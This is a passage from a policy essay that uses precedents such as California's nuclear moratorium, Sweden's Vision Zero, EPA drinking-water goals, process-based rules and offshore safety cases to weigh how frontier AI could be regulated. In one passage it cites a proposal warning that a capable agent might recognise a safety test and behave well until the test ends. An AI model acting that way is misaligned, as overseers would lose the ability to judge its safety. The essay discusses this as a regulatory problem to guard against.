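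This rule produced no technology because it put pressure on companies that could not solve the problem. A carmaker that faced losing its sales could pay engineers to work on the exhaust, but a Californian power company could not build a national waste repository, because disposal is the federal government's responsibility. The federal government lost nothing when California refused to license a plant.

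What California lost because of the bar depends on what would have happened without it. At full size, Sundesert would have been slightly smaller than Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, which produced more than 8% of the electricity generated in California in 2025. Running 85% of the time, Sundesert would have produced about 14 terawatt-hours a year. If this had replaced power from natural gas, it would have avoided very roughly 5 or 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually. But the Energy Commission had already cut the proposal in half, and power companies across the United States cancelled about a hundred planned reactors in those decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to California's law.

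The legislators of 1976 were right to doubt that a solution would arrive soon. Federal law required the government to start collecting spent fuel by 1998, but the government still has no permanent place to put it. More than 1,600 tons remain about 100 feet from the Pacific at San Onofre, a closed California plant that the bar did not cover, according to the Office of Representative Mike Levin's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (2026). The bar probably spared the state a similar amount from a full-sized Sundesert.

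Support for the bar has nevertheless weakened. In February 2026, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon filed a bill that could have exempted certain reactor designs and so in effect ended the bar, according to Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026). By May, lawmakers had turned the bill into a study, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). The bar therefore stayed in force when Governor Newsom signed the bill, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (2026) announced on September 30. The study will assess whether new plants could help the state reach its goal of zero-carbon electricity by 2045.

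### Who would make AI wait

The Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group, has argued since March 2023 for stopping some AI work. Its open letter that month asked developers to pause training the strongest systems for six months. The letter also said developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The group recalled in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that nobody paused. In October 2025 it organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably.

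The group's recent demands concern recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build their own successors. In September 2026 its policy director called for immediate limits on the practice (Brakel, 2026). In November, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the group published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Its president, Anthony Aguirre, wrote that if Anthropic is serious about safety, it should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and campaign for a law requiring its rivals to stop too. Its chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies endangering everyone to enrich themselves".

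Aguirre and Tegmark had also signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and many others. The statement says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges. But it does not ask Anthropic to stop any particular work, so some signatories may not support a halt.

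In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable AI agents that plan over long periods. They argued that safety tests of such an agent would be either dangerous or uninformative, because the agent might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. If they are right, a developer cannot prove that such an agent is safe by building and testing it.

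The advocates' best evidence comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, or 10,000 times a limit of one in a million a year. Hubinger's figure covers AI from all developers and is one person's judgment, but the actual risk could be far lower and still exceed any limit the public would plausibly accept. Lowering the standard to what developers can meet would then mean accepting a danger the public never agreed to.

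These proposals are less precise than California's law, which specifies what someone must demonstrate and who decides whether they have. Aguirre's demand has no stated end point. The 2025 statement's end point requires a scientific consensus, but the statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would count them.

### What waiting costs, and whether it ends

Waiting delays AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Suppose people would give up 100 years of those benefits to avoid a catastrophe. A one-year halt is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, which is a modest requirement for someone who shares Hubinger's estimate. But if safety research makes no progress during the year, or needs experiments with models that the halt forbids, the world loses a year of benefits and faces the same danger afterwards. California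 has waited fifty years for a nuclear waste repository and still has none, although it has avoided the waste that new plants would have produced.

The activity may also move elsewhere. Californian power companies own part of Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona, and buy some of its electricity, as Penn (2026) notes in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*. The state's bar has kept new waste out of California, but Californians still use nuclear power. The car limits were harder to escape because they applied to every new car sold in the country, wherever it was built. A government could regulate the sale of AI models in the same way, but this would not stop a company from training a model abroad or using it internally. Anthropic raised the possibility of a slowdown in June 2026, but said a slowdown would need global coordination because less cautious developers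 could otherwise use the time to catch up, according to heise online's *Skynet scenario*.

Critics of California's bar think it has outlasted its purpose. Calderon says the state chose it "based on the technologies and needs of that era". California now wants to eliminate fossil fuels from its electricity supply, and supporters of nuclear power argue that it needs plants that run when there is no sun or wind. Opponents reply that new reactors would raise electricity prices already almost twice the national average, and that solar, wind and batteries are cheaper. Haakon Williams, who runs an anti-nuclear group, calls it "reckless" in Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026) to lift the bar while the federal government is weakening nuclear safety rules.

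But the original reason for the bar, the lack of a permanent waste site, still applies. Penn reports that lawmakers are much less worried about it than they were. If they repeal the bar, they will do so because going without nuclear power now seems worse than it did, which can be a sensible reason to change a rule. The case suggests that a halt needs regular dates for reconsidering it as well as a condition for ending it, since meeting the condition may depend on someone who has no reason to act.

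### Which conditions hold for AI

Technology forcing worked on cars partly because a few large companies made most of them, so the EPA knew whom to regulate. A handful of companies likewise train the strongest AI models. But it is also easier for a small group of companies to all miss a standard together, and AI companies' written policies tempt them to do so. Anthropic's old escape clause and its current promises to delay a model both depend on what rivals do, so each company can wait for another to meet the standard first. A law would reverse this incentive if it let the first company to meet a standard sell its new model while the others could not.

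Measurement is a larger obstacle. A technician can measure how much carbon monoxide a car emits, but there is no comparable test of whether a model is misaligned. METR and Anthropic could not even be sure whether AI had doubled the pace of AI research. Security is easier to test because a government can hire skilled attackers to try to steal the weights, though their failure would not prove that a determined state would also fail.

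A threat to block a new AI model could be more believable than the threat to close the car industry. A company whose newest model fails could keep selling its older ones, so blocking the new one would not put most of the company's staff out of work. No US law yet gives the government this power, though the Senate proposal would, at least for release. Enforcing a ban on recursive self-improvement would be much harder, because inspectors would have to see how companies use their models in their own research, whereas anyone can see whether a power company is building a reactor.

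The car precedent therefore applies best to protecting model weights. RAND thought that most of the remaining work for SL5 was engineering. Companies can buy equipment from outside suppliers, who would profit from a strict rule, and governments could supply what private firms cannot, such as background checks. A binding deadline with enforceable intermediate levels might bring that protection sooner. But nobody knows what to build to prove that a highly capable model is aligned, or how long it would take. A binding standard for alignment could last for decades, like California's bar, so its supporters have to argue that the danger is unacceptable even if the technology never comes.

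## The case for keeping the standard as a stated goal beside lesser duties

People who think a halt of several decades would sacrifice too much can still keep the standard as an aspirational one, meaning a declared goal with no penalty for missing it. They can then add easier duties that are binding. With both written down, anyone can compare what safety would require with what a company must do now.

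Suppose the goal is a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in a million, and the binding duties are to protect the model's weights from criminals and to publish an honest estimate of the risk. A developer that estimates one in a thousand may carry on, but its published estimate shows that it misses the goal by a factor of a thousand. If it estimates one in five hundred a year later, the public can see that the estimated risk has doubled. California's SB 53 imposes only the lesser kind of duty and sets no goal for the level of risk.

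### When an unreachable goal makes sense

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and his colleagues have made the most careful defence of goals that nobody expects to reach. Their main example is Vision Zero, which the Swedish parliament adopted in October 1997. Its long-term aim is that nobody is killed or seriously injured in road traffic. The most common criticism was that such a goal is irrational. In *Vision Zero*, Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) tested the goal against general criteria for rational goals and concluded that it is not irrational.

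Edvardsson and Hansson had published the criteria in 2005. They start from the idea that people set a goal to help bring about what it describes, so a good goal is one that guides and motivates action. Rosencrantz (2006), in *Rational policy goals*, explains the four properties this takes:

- A precise goal makes clear which way to go, how far and by when. "Achieve a better society" is not precise.
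- An evaluable goal lets people measure their progress. A target for pollution too low for instruments to detect is not evaluable.
- An approachable goal is one that people can get closer to.
- A motivating goal makes people want to do the work.

The third property allows for unreachable goals, because people can approach a goal without achieving it. Nobody expects to fully secure liberty or justice, yet both have guided political movements for centuries. Rosencrantz and his colleagues add that governments rarely ask their workplace safety agencies to find the economically ideal number of fatal accidents. They treat every death as a failure, even though they know that money for safety is limited.

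The argument for keeping the standard is weakest on motivation. Rosencrantz concedes that people may stop trying to close the gap when performance falls very far short of a goal, and he leaves open whether this applies to Vision Zero. In interviews with 20 Swedish local politicians in the mid-2000s, most called the goal important but unrealistic, and a few saw no point in a vision that nobody could achieve. But the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik found in 1993 that counties with highly ambitious numerical targets had improved road safety the most, though those counties may have cared more about safety to begin with.

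### Vision Zero on the roads

Vision Zero changed the goal of Swedish road engineers from fewer crashes to no deaths. Roundabouts tend to cause more crashes than traffic lights but fewer deaths, because cars go through them more slowly. An engineer would therefore choose a roundabout over lights only under the new goal.

Parliament soon added an interim target of cutting deaths from about 540 a year to 270 by 2007. Deaths rose to 591 in 2000, according to Statistics Denmark, and were still at 440 in 2005. Rosencrantz warned at the time that, because Vision Zero has no final date, the government could always replace a missed interim target with a weaker one. In 2009 parliament set a maximum of 220 deaths in 2020, which was lower than the first target but due 13 years later. Sweden met the new target with 204 deaths, according to the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021*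 (2021), though the pandemic probably helped.

Sweden's next target is at most 133 road deaths in 2030, the same number that a European Union target had implied for 2020. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official statistics, counts 203 deaths in 2025. That is the lowest figure since the Second World War but only one fewer than in 2020. Deaths would have to fall by about 8% a year to reach the target.

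It is hard to tell how much of the long decline Vision Zero caused, because neighbouring countries improved by similar amounts. The 1997 rates below are the deaths listed by Statistics Denmark and SYDOS's *Number of persons killed in road traffic accidents*, divided by population. For 2025, the Danish rate is from the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* and the Norwegian rate is from ETSC's *A two-speed Europe on road safety* (2026). The Finnish and British rates use death counts from Statistics Finland's *Statistics on road traffic accidents 2025, December* and Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026).

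| Country | Road deaths per 100,000 people, 1997 | Road deaths per 100,000 people, 2025 | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 9.3 | 2.3 | 75% |
| Norway | 6.9 | 1.9 | 72% |
| Sweden | 6.1 | 1.9 | 69% |
| Britain | 6.2 | 2.3 | 63% |
| Finland | 8.5 | 3.2 | 62% |

Sweden's fall in road deaths looks slightly larger than it was, because its statistics have systematically excluded suicides only since 2010. The 2025 count for Britain leaves out Northern Ireland, which may have a similar effect. Denmark, Norway and Finland all adopted goals like Sweden's, so they cannot show what would have happened without one. Britain did not adopt Vision Zero nationally, and its road safety improved almost as much. The Netherlands has followed an approach similar to Vision Zero since the 1990s, yet ETSC reports that its road death rate is higher than it was a decade ago.

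The best statistical evidence comes from Norway. In *Does empirical evidence support the effectiveness of the Safe System approach*, Elvik and Nævestad (2023) studied Norway's methods for pursuing Vision Zero, such as designing roads so that ordinary mistakes do not kill. They think it highly likely that safety improved more with these methods than it would have without them, but say their models cannot prove it.

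A stronger argument for keeping the standard as a stated goal is that it shows people where they fall short. Sweden's transport agency analyses deaths, injuries and a set of indicators every year and presents the results at a conference, according to Trafikverket's *Effects of Vision Zero*. One indicator, the share of traffic on state roads that keeps to the speed limit, was 49% in 2020, against a goal of 80%, and had barely changed since 1996. The government relaunched Vision Zero in 2016 because progress had stalled, and the transport agency then began lowering the limit on many roads without a central barrier. Elvik (2023) used the ideal itself as a yardstick for Norway in *What would a road safety policy fully consistent with safe system principles*, and estimated that following its principles perfectly would cut deaths by 50–70%.

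### Drinking water and PFAS

The US Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974 puts both a goal and a lesser duty into law. For each contaminant, the EPA normally sets a health goal at which it expects no harm, with a margin of safety and without regard to cost. It then sets an enforceable limit as close to the goal as feasible, taking cost into account. For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, the goal is usually zero.

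Separating the goal from the enforceable limit avoids the problem with Section 112 of the Clean Air Act. The EPA's belief that any exposure to a carcinogen is risky determines only the goal, so the agency can still set a limit that water utilities can meet. The EPA still moved slowly, and in 1986 Congress lost patience and ordered it to regulate 83 contaminants.

The EPA's rule for arsenic in drinking water shows how a goal and a limit work together. In 2001 the agency set a goal of zero and cut the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. It thought a limit of 3 was feasible but did not consider the extra benefit worth the cost, and a 1996 amendment allowed it to choose 10 for that reason. A town whose water contains 7 parts per billion therefore complies, but its utility must send customers a yearly report that lists the 7 beside the limit of 10 and the goal of zero.

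In April 2024 the EPA set limits for PFAS, long-lasting chemicals used in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. For the two best-known, PFOA and PFOS, it set a goal of zero and a limit of 4 parts per trillion, the lowest concentration that laboratories could reliably measure. For three others it set both the goal and the limit at 10 parts per trillion, and it added a combined limit for certain mixtures. Water utilities had until 2029 to comply.

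In May 2025, under a new administration, the EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give utilities until 2031 to meet them. It planned to withdraw and reconsider the other limits. In September it asked a federal appeals court to strike those down, arguing that the agency had skipped a required step in 2024. Environmental groups objected that the law forbids weakening a drinking-water limit.

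The two-year extension for PFOA and PFOS would keep the goal of zero, so customers could still see how far their water is from it. The withdrawal would remove both the goals and the limits for the other chemicals. Declaring a health goal therefore does little to protect it from an agency that wants to start again.

A goal can also stay in place for decades without anyone moving closer to it. The EPA must review each limit every six years. In 2010 it said it would revise the limits for two industrial solvents, TCE and PCE, for which the goal is zero. More than a decade later, both limits were still 5 parts per billion, the level the agency had set for TCE in 1987 and PCE in 1991.

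### The Clean Water Act's goal for 1985

In the Clean Water Act of 1972, Congress declared a national goal that "the discharge of pollutants into the navigable waters be eliminated by 1985". This goal was more precise than Vision Zero by Hansson's criteria because it had a date. The binding part of the law was milder, since it let factories and sewage plants discharge pollutants if they had a permit, which set limits based on available technology.

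American rivers still receive discharged pollutants, but they have become cleaner. The economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro found in 2019 that the share of waters unsafe for fishing fell by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. They credited part of the improvement to federal grants for sewage treatment, which Congress could have paid without declaring any goal.

The goal did have one legal use. Congress told the EPA to set its stricter technology limits at levels that would make "reasonable further progress" towards ending discharges, and to require zero discharge from an industry wherever this was technically and economically achievable. The EPA has required zero discharge from some industries. In 2024 it told coal power plants to stop discharging several kinds of wastewater, although it moved to delay some of the deadlines the following year.

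The goal had much less effect after its date passed. Congress never set a new date, and the EPA has left many industries' limits unchanged for decades. Even meeting the goal would have left a large pollution problem, because the law defines a discharge as coming from a pipe, ditch or similar source, and it exempts most farm runoff. A final date makes a goal more precise only until that date arrives. Sweden has avoided this problem by giving Vision Zero no final date and setting a new interim target each time the last one expires.

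### Anthropic's two columns

Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic calls the recommendations the "north star" for its safety planning and policy work. When it announced them, Anthropic said its Risk Reports would address any gaps between its current measures and the recommendations, and hoped that publicising the gaps would lead to better policy.

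The recommendations meet the four criteria best on security, where a company can approach them by moving up RAND's levels and outside experts can test its progress. They do worse on alignment, which nobody can yet measure reliably. They are also imprecise, because they have no date and rely on phrases such as "significantly more likely". Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

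Sweden's interim targets count deaths, as Vision Zero does, so meeting one brings the country closer to the goal. Anthropic's Roadmap goals are supposed to serve the same purpose, but several, such as launching moonshot security projects, measure activity instead of safety.

The higher standard has still been of some use as a stated goal. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends protection even against malicious employees with the highest level of access, and controls that not even the chief executive can bypass. The ASL-3 security standard did not require protection against most insiders with access to the weights, so anyone who read only that standard could have overlooked the danger they pose.

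A stated standard also lets outsiders hold the company to it. In version 3.0, the recommendation for the research threshold that Anthropic declared met in November would probably require security at about RAND's SL4. If the disputed security reviews were right, the company fell short of what it had said safety requires. Critics could not have made that point as simply if the company had published only its own plans.

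Anthropic is the first to judge the gap. In its Risk Reports, it must state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendation. METR and other outsiders may disagree publicly, but the policy's required yearly outside check covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

Anthropic can also rewrite the recommendations. Its promise to try not to weaken goals it cannot reach applies only to the Roadmap, and it expects the upper column to "evolve significantly". If the company lowered a recommendation whenever it fell behind, it would close the gap between its practice and the recommendation without making anyone safer.

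### Whether a goal without a penalty is worth keeping

When missing a goal has no consequences, people who do not intend to pursue it can still use it to deflect criticism. Western Australia consulted more than 4,000 people on an ambitious long-term vision for road safety. Researchers recommended lower speed limits, which they expected to prevent 1,600 deaths and serious injuries over 12 years. The public objected, and the state's road safety council settled for demonstration projects. An AI company could likewise cite its recommendations when asked what safety requires, while its own plans commit it to less.

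People may also come to see failure as normal when a goal is repeatedly missed. Half of Swedish traffic has broken the speed limit for a quarter of a century, and each annual report of this may make it less shocking. *National Road Safety Policy in Sweden* points out another weakness in that Sweden has not specified what each authority must achieve towards Vision Zero. An authority with no specified share of the goal cannot clearly fail. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations have the same defect, because no individual developer is obliged to meet them.

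Defenders reply that without the goal, no one could measure the failure. If the Swedish government dropped its goal of 80% compliance with speed limits, half of drivers would still speed, but officials would no longer have to explain the shortfall. This is a good reason to prefer a stated goal to none, but it does not show that a goal is better than a binding rule, since a regulator can both measure how far a company falls short of a rule and punish the company.

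| Goal | What connects it to binding duties | Who measures the gap | What has followed a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Zero | Little, apart from interim targets without penalties | A government agency, every year | New targets and a relaunch |
| Health goals for drinking water | Limits must be as close to the goal as is feasible | Utilities, which report to customers every year | Some tighter limits, some long delays |
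| No discharges by 1985 | Technology limits must make progress towards it | Nobody on a regular schedule | No new date |
| Anthropic's industry recommendations | Duties to report, and Roadmap goals that do not bind | Anthropic, with some outside review | Too early to judge |

A stated goal works when it changes decisions, as when a Swedish engineer chooses a roundabout or the EPA forbids coal plants to discharge wastewater, rather than just appearing in speeches while budgets and rules stay the same. Whether the goal is tied to binding duties seems to matter most. Under both water laws, the EPA has to justify any limit that stops short of the goal, and environmental groups can sue if its reasons are poor. Sweden has managed without such a duty, but it has an agency that counts the deaths every year and does not get to define success.

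An AI law could state that a company with the most dangerous models ought to have security at SL5, and require the company to adopt every feasible measure that brings it closer to that level. Each year, outside inspectors would publish the level the company had reached, and only the legislature could change the goal. The company could still run its models while it fell short, so this would not satisfy anyone who thinks the remaining danger is unacceptable.

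## The case for requiring good process instead of a safe outcome

A regulator could also drop the goal of a safe outcome and require only that a developer look for dangers, plan for them and follow the plan, much as California and New York now do. Supporters think this is often the best a law can do when nobody can show that a system is safe. Their best argument is that the people who run a dangerous operation usually know more about it than any official, and a duty to plan makes them use what they know.

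### Duties of result and duties of means

Lawyers in France and some other countries distinguish an obligation of result from an obligation of means. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel has an obligation of result, and breaches it by losing the parcel. A surgeon usually has only an obligation of means, which requires treating the patient with skill and care but not curing them.

English-speaking lawyers have several phrases for duties of means, and some demand more than others. "Reasonable care" is the care a sensible person would take in the same position. "Best efforts", found mostly in contracts, requires someone to pursue a goal seriously even at some sacrifice, though courts disagree about how much this adds to reasonable care. British safety law often requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer must take every precaution unless its cost is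 grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove, so a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory.

Suppose a valve cracks at a chemical plant and the escaping gas does $100 million of harm. A backup valve would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of such a leak over the plant's life from 2% to 1%. It would therefore have reduced the expected harm by about $1 million, half its price, and most of the plant's careful competitors do without one.

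| Duty | What the company had to do | Is it liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Prevent leaks | Yes, however careful it was |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Take any precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate | Probably, because twice the benefit is hardly gross |
| Best efforts | Pursue the goal of no leaks seriously, even at some cost | Depends on the court |
| Reasonable care | Do what a sensible company would do | Probably not |
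| Process duty | Analyse the hazards, write a plan and follow it | No, unless it skipped a step |

Under reasonable care, best efforts or the British test, a judge can decide whether the company's precautions were good enough, while under a pure process duty the judge decides only whether it took the required steps. California moved through most of this range in two years. SB 1047 would have required developers to provide assurance in an earlier version and to take reasonable care in a later one. SB 53 requires them to publish a plan.

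### When a regulator should ask for a plan

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain when process duties work better than the alternatives. Prescribing equipment works well if firms are alike and their technology is stable, because one good design then suits them all. Regulators can instead limit results, such as emissions, if they can measure them cheaply. If firms differ widely and regulators cannot measure the results, requiring firms to plan may be the only useful option.

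Meat is a good example. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but plants sometimes have to ship perishable meat before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) therefore told meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at each stage of production and choose "critical control points" where they could remove them. A plant that cooks ham might choose the oven and set a minimum temperature. It must then monitor the temperature, keep records and correct any failure.

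Some firms would gain from such planning but do not do it. Coglianese and Lazer describe a firm that sees a 10% chance that a study of its operations will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm, which will pay for it only if it costs less than that. If it costs more, the government can order the study, and the firm will willingly adopt any savings it finds. Massachusetts relied on this willingness when it required companies to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of their projects.

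Firms have less reason to look for safety measures that only cost them money. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a change that costs the firm $2 million and benefits only the public, and that the government will then require it. The study now has an expected value of minus $100,000, even before the firm pays for it, so the firm would rather not do it. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that in such cases the government must require both planning and action, and must see enough of the planning to tell whether the firm has hidden something. They think most cases are probably like this.

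Requiring good process therefore does not avoid the problem that kept the EPA from listing carcinogens. A law can make firms more willing to look for hazards by not requiring them to act on what they find, but they will then act only when doing so saves them at least as much money as it costs.

### How well frontier AI fits

Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the technology changes so fast that a prescribed safeguard could be outdated before the rule took effect. Developers also know far more about their models than officials do.

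But a ham producer can plan well because microbiologists know what temperature kills bacteria. AI developers have no comparable figure for misalignment, so a developer may carefully follow a plan without anyone knowing whether the plan is sufficient. Developers know more than regulators, but they may know only slightly more about the most serious dangers.

The US rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 sites, too many for officials to design safeguards for each. But only a handful of companies train the strongest AI models, so a well-staffed regulator could study each company. It could also test some results directly, such as how well a company protects its models' weights.

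AI companies have weaker incentives to plan honestly than food companies do. A food company that poisons its customers soon loses them. An AI company could cause a catastrophe that costs the world many times the company's entire value, which is the most the company could lose. Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a firm can most easily conceal the hazards that only its own experts would notice. A dangerous ability in a model that never leaves the company is such a hazard.

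### What planning rules have achieved

The best evidence for planning rules concerns toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring manufacturers to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare plants under these laws with plants elsewhere. The regulated plants cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source.

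Her comparison across states is important because before-and-after figures make these laws look more effective than they are. Massachusetts partly credited its law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states without comparable programmes also did better than the national average.

Plants report their own releases, however, so some of the apparent improvement could come from changes in reporting rather than lower releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution-prevention plans, points out that monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures.

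The benefit may also fade. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* cites Bennear's study, among others, for the finding that planning eventually turns into paperwork at some firms. At first, managers pay attention to problems they had ignored and solve the easier ones, but it is harder to keep their attention after that.

After the USDA introduced its planning rule, the share of samples with *Salmonella* fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the kind of meat. Illnesses from seven important food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But the department closely examined 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations at 44, and 42 had not fully analysed their hazards. Those 47 were less than 1% of the plants it inspects, so they may not have been typical.

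The USDA had inspectors in every plant, but they were trained to judge whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Staff in its two largest offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans. The Food and Drug Administration, which inspects fish processors, could visit each one only once a year. On about half of these visits, the production line chosen for inspection was not running, so inspectors could check only the records. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors still had plans that violated the rule.

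Even a bad plan may be better than none. But the USDA also set limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* and tested meat for both, so the plans may not account for all of the improvement. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that these food figures don't rule out other causes.

### A code of practice without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can happen when nobody enforces a process duty. The industry's American trade association created the programme in 1989, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. One code required members to keep reducing waste, without saying by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

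One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Members of the programme started out dirtier than other companies and, in the main analysis, improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for the fixed characteristics of each firm or plant, so they could not firmly conclude that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but they found no sign that it had helped.

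The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, companies outside the programme improved faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have protected dirty companies by making them look like clean ones, and perhaps shifted public attention to non-members. Members may still have done better at something the study did not measure, such as preventing accidents.

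They contrast this with the nuclear industry, where American power companies set up their own safety institute, backed by a federal regulator, after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one of these cases the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. The nuclear industry also had fewer firms and less competition, so the threat of closure may not explain all of its success.

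The industry later said it had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a modern management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that successful programmes use pressure from governments or campaign groups to discipline members, and that they judge compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties.

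### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. After a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen, Britain began requiring offshore operators to write safety cases. Before starting work, an operator must now use its safety case to convince the regulator that its plans are based on rigorous analysis.

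The National Academies report that this takes a lot of effort. The regulator's engineers examine each case intensively and often help the operator improve it. They then visit platforms, sometimes for long periods, to check whether crews do what the case describes. The British regulator gives few detailed instructions because it fears that operators would otherwise leave the thinking to the government.

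American offshore rules used to be mostly narrow instructions. Critics thought these encouraged companies to follow a checklist and ignore dangers that arise when several things go wrong together. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the United States also made operators set up safety management systems. The regulator had trouble hiring technical staff, so it does not approve each system in advance. Instead, operators must have an outside audit within two years and every three years after that.

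Disasters are so rare that it is hard to show which country's method prevents more of them. The National Academies recommend collecting data on near misses, but doubt that near misses track the risk of a major accident closely enough to be the basis for enforceable limits. The case for the British system therefore depends mostly on the quality of its reviews, not on a measured fall in disasters.

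The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft shows how badly a safety case can go wrong. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The Nimrod had flown for decades, so the people responsible assumed it was safe and wrote documents to confirm it. They missed a serious fire hazard that had been part of the design for many years.

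A developer that wants to release a model is similarly tempted to argue for the conclusion it needs. Anthropic's Risk Reports face at least one check that the Nimrod's safety case lacked. METR reviewed one of the reports and publicly disputed part of its reasoning, though METR cannot stop a release.

### Two ways that procedures replace safety

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman described how companies can end up defining the law that governs them. Civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers, especially the most visible ones, responded by creating anti-discrimination offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers came to see these measures as complying with the law, and eventually judges did too. Judges often treated having a procedure as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether the procedure worked.

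Safety rules can similarly give a company a defense after an accident. King and Lenox noted that a chemical company could cite its membership of Responsible Care as proof that it had followed accepted practice. If victims of an AI disaster sued, the developer could likewise argue that its framework resembled everyone else's, even if no framework in the industry was good enough.

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, criticised the spread of auditing on different grounds. An auditor who cannot examine a hazard directly will examine the company's system for controlling it. The company then improves what the auditor looks at, such as manuals, logs and signatures. Some people in the offshore industry call this "pencil-whipping", which means documenting a safety system at length with little regard for how people actually work. The Food and Drug Administration's visits to idle fish-processing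 lines had the same weakness, and so do the audits in the White House Accord.

The auditor may also have a reason to be lenient. Coglianese and Lazer warn that when companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will probably try to please them, so the government has to check both the company and the auditor.

Defenders of process duties reply that companies game outcome standards as well. The National Academies give examples of organisations that manipulate their data or meet a test without addressing the real problem. Regulators also tend to measure what is easy to measure rather than what matters most. A law that limited how often a model fails a standard safety test would encourage developers to train their models to pass that test. Coglianese and Lazer accept that some firms will comply only superficially, but argue that a process duty can still be worth having if the alternatives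 are no better.

This is a good reply when officials have no trustworthy result to measure, as with alignment, but it does little to justify relying on process alone when they have such a result, such as a developer's own finding that its model is dangerous.

### Which of these features AI rules have

Edelman's and Power's criticisms apply most strongly where nobody outside the company can reject a bad plan.

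| Rule | Must the firm follow its plan? | Which outsider judges the plan? | Does anyone measure the result? | What can happen to a firm that fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety cases | Yes | The regulator's experts, before work starts | Only partly, since disasters are rare | The regulator can refuse to let it start |
| US meat and poultry rule | Yes | Government inspectors, often years later | Yes, by testing for bacteria | Government enforcement |
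| Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals | No | A planner whom the state has authorised | Yes, from the firm's reports | Penalties for not planning |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes, in principle | Nobody | Yes, from the firm's reports to the government | Expulsion, which never happened |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Nobody who can reject it | No | Fines |
| White House Accord | Only voluntarily | An outside auditor, who checks that controls work | No | Criticism |

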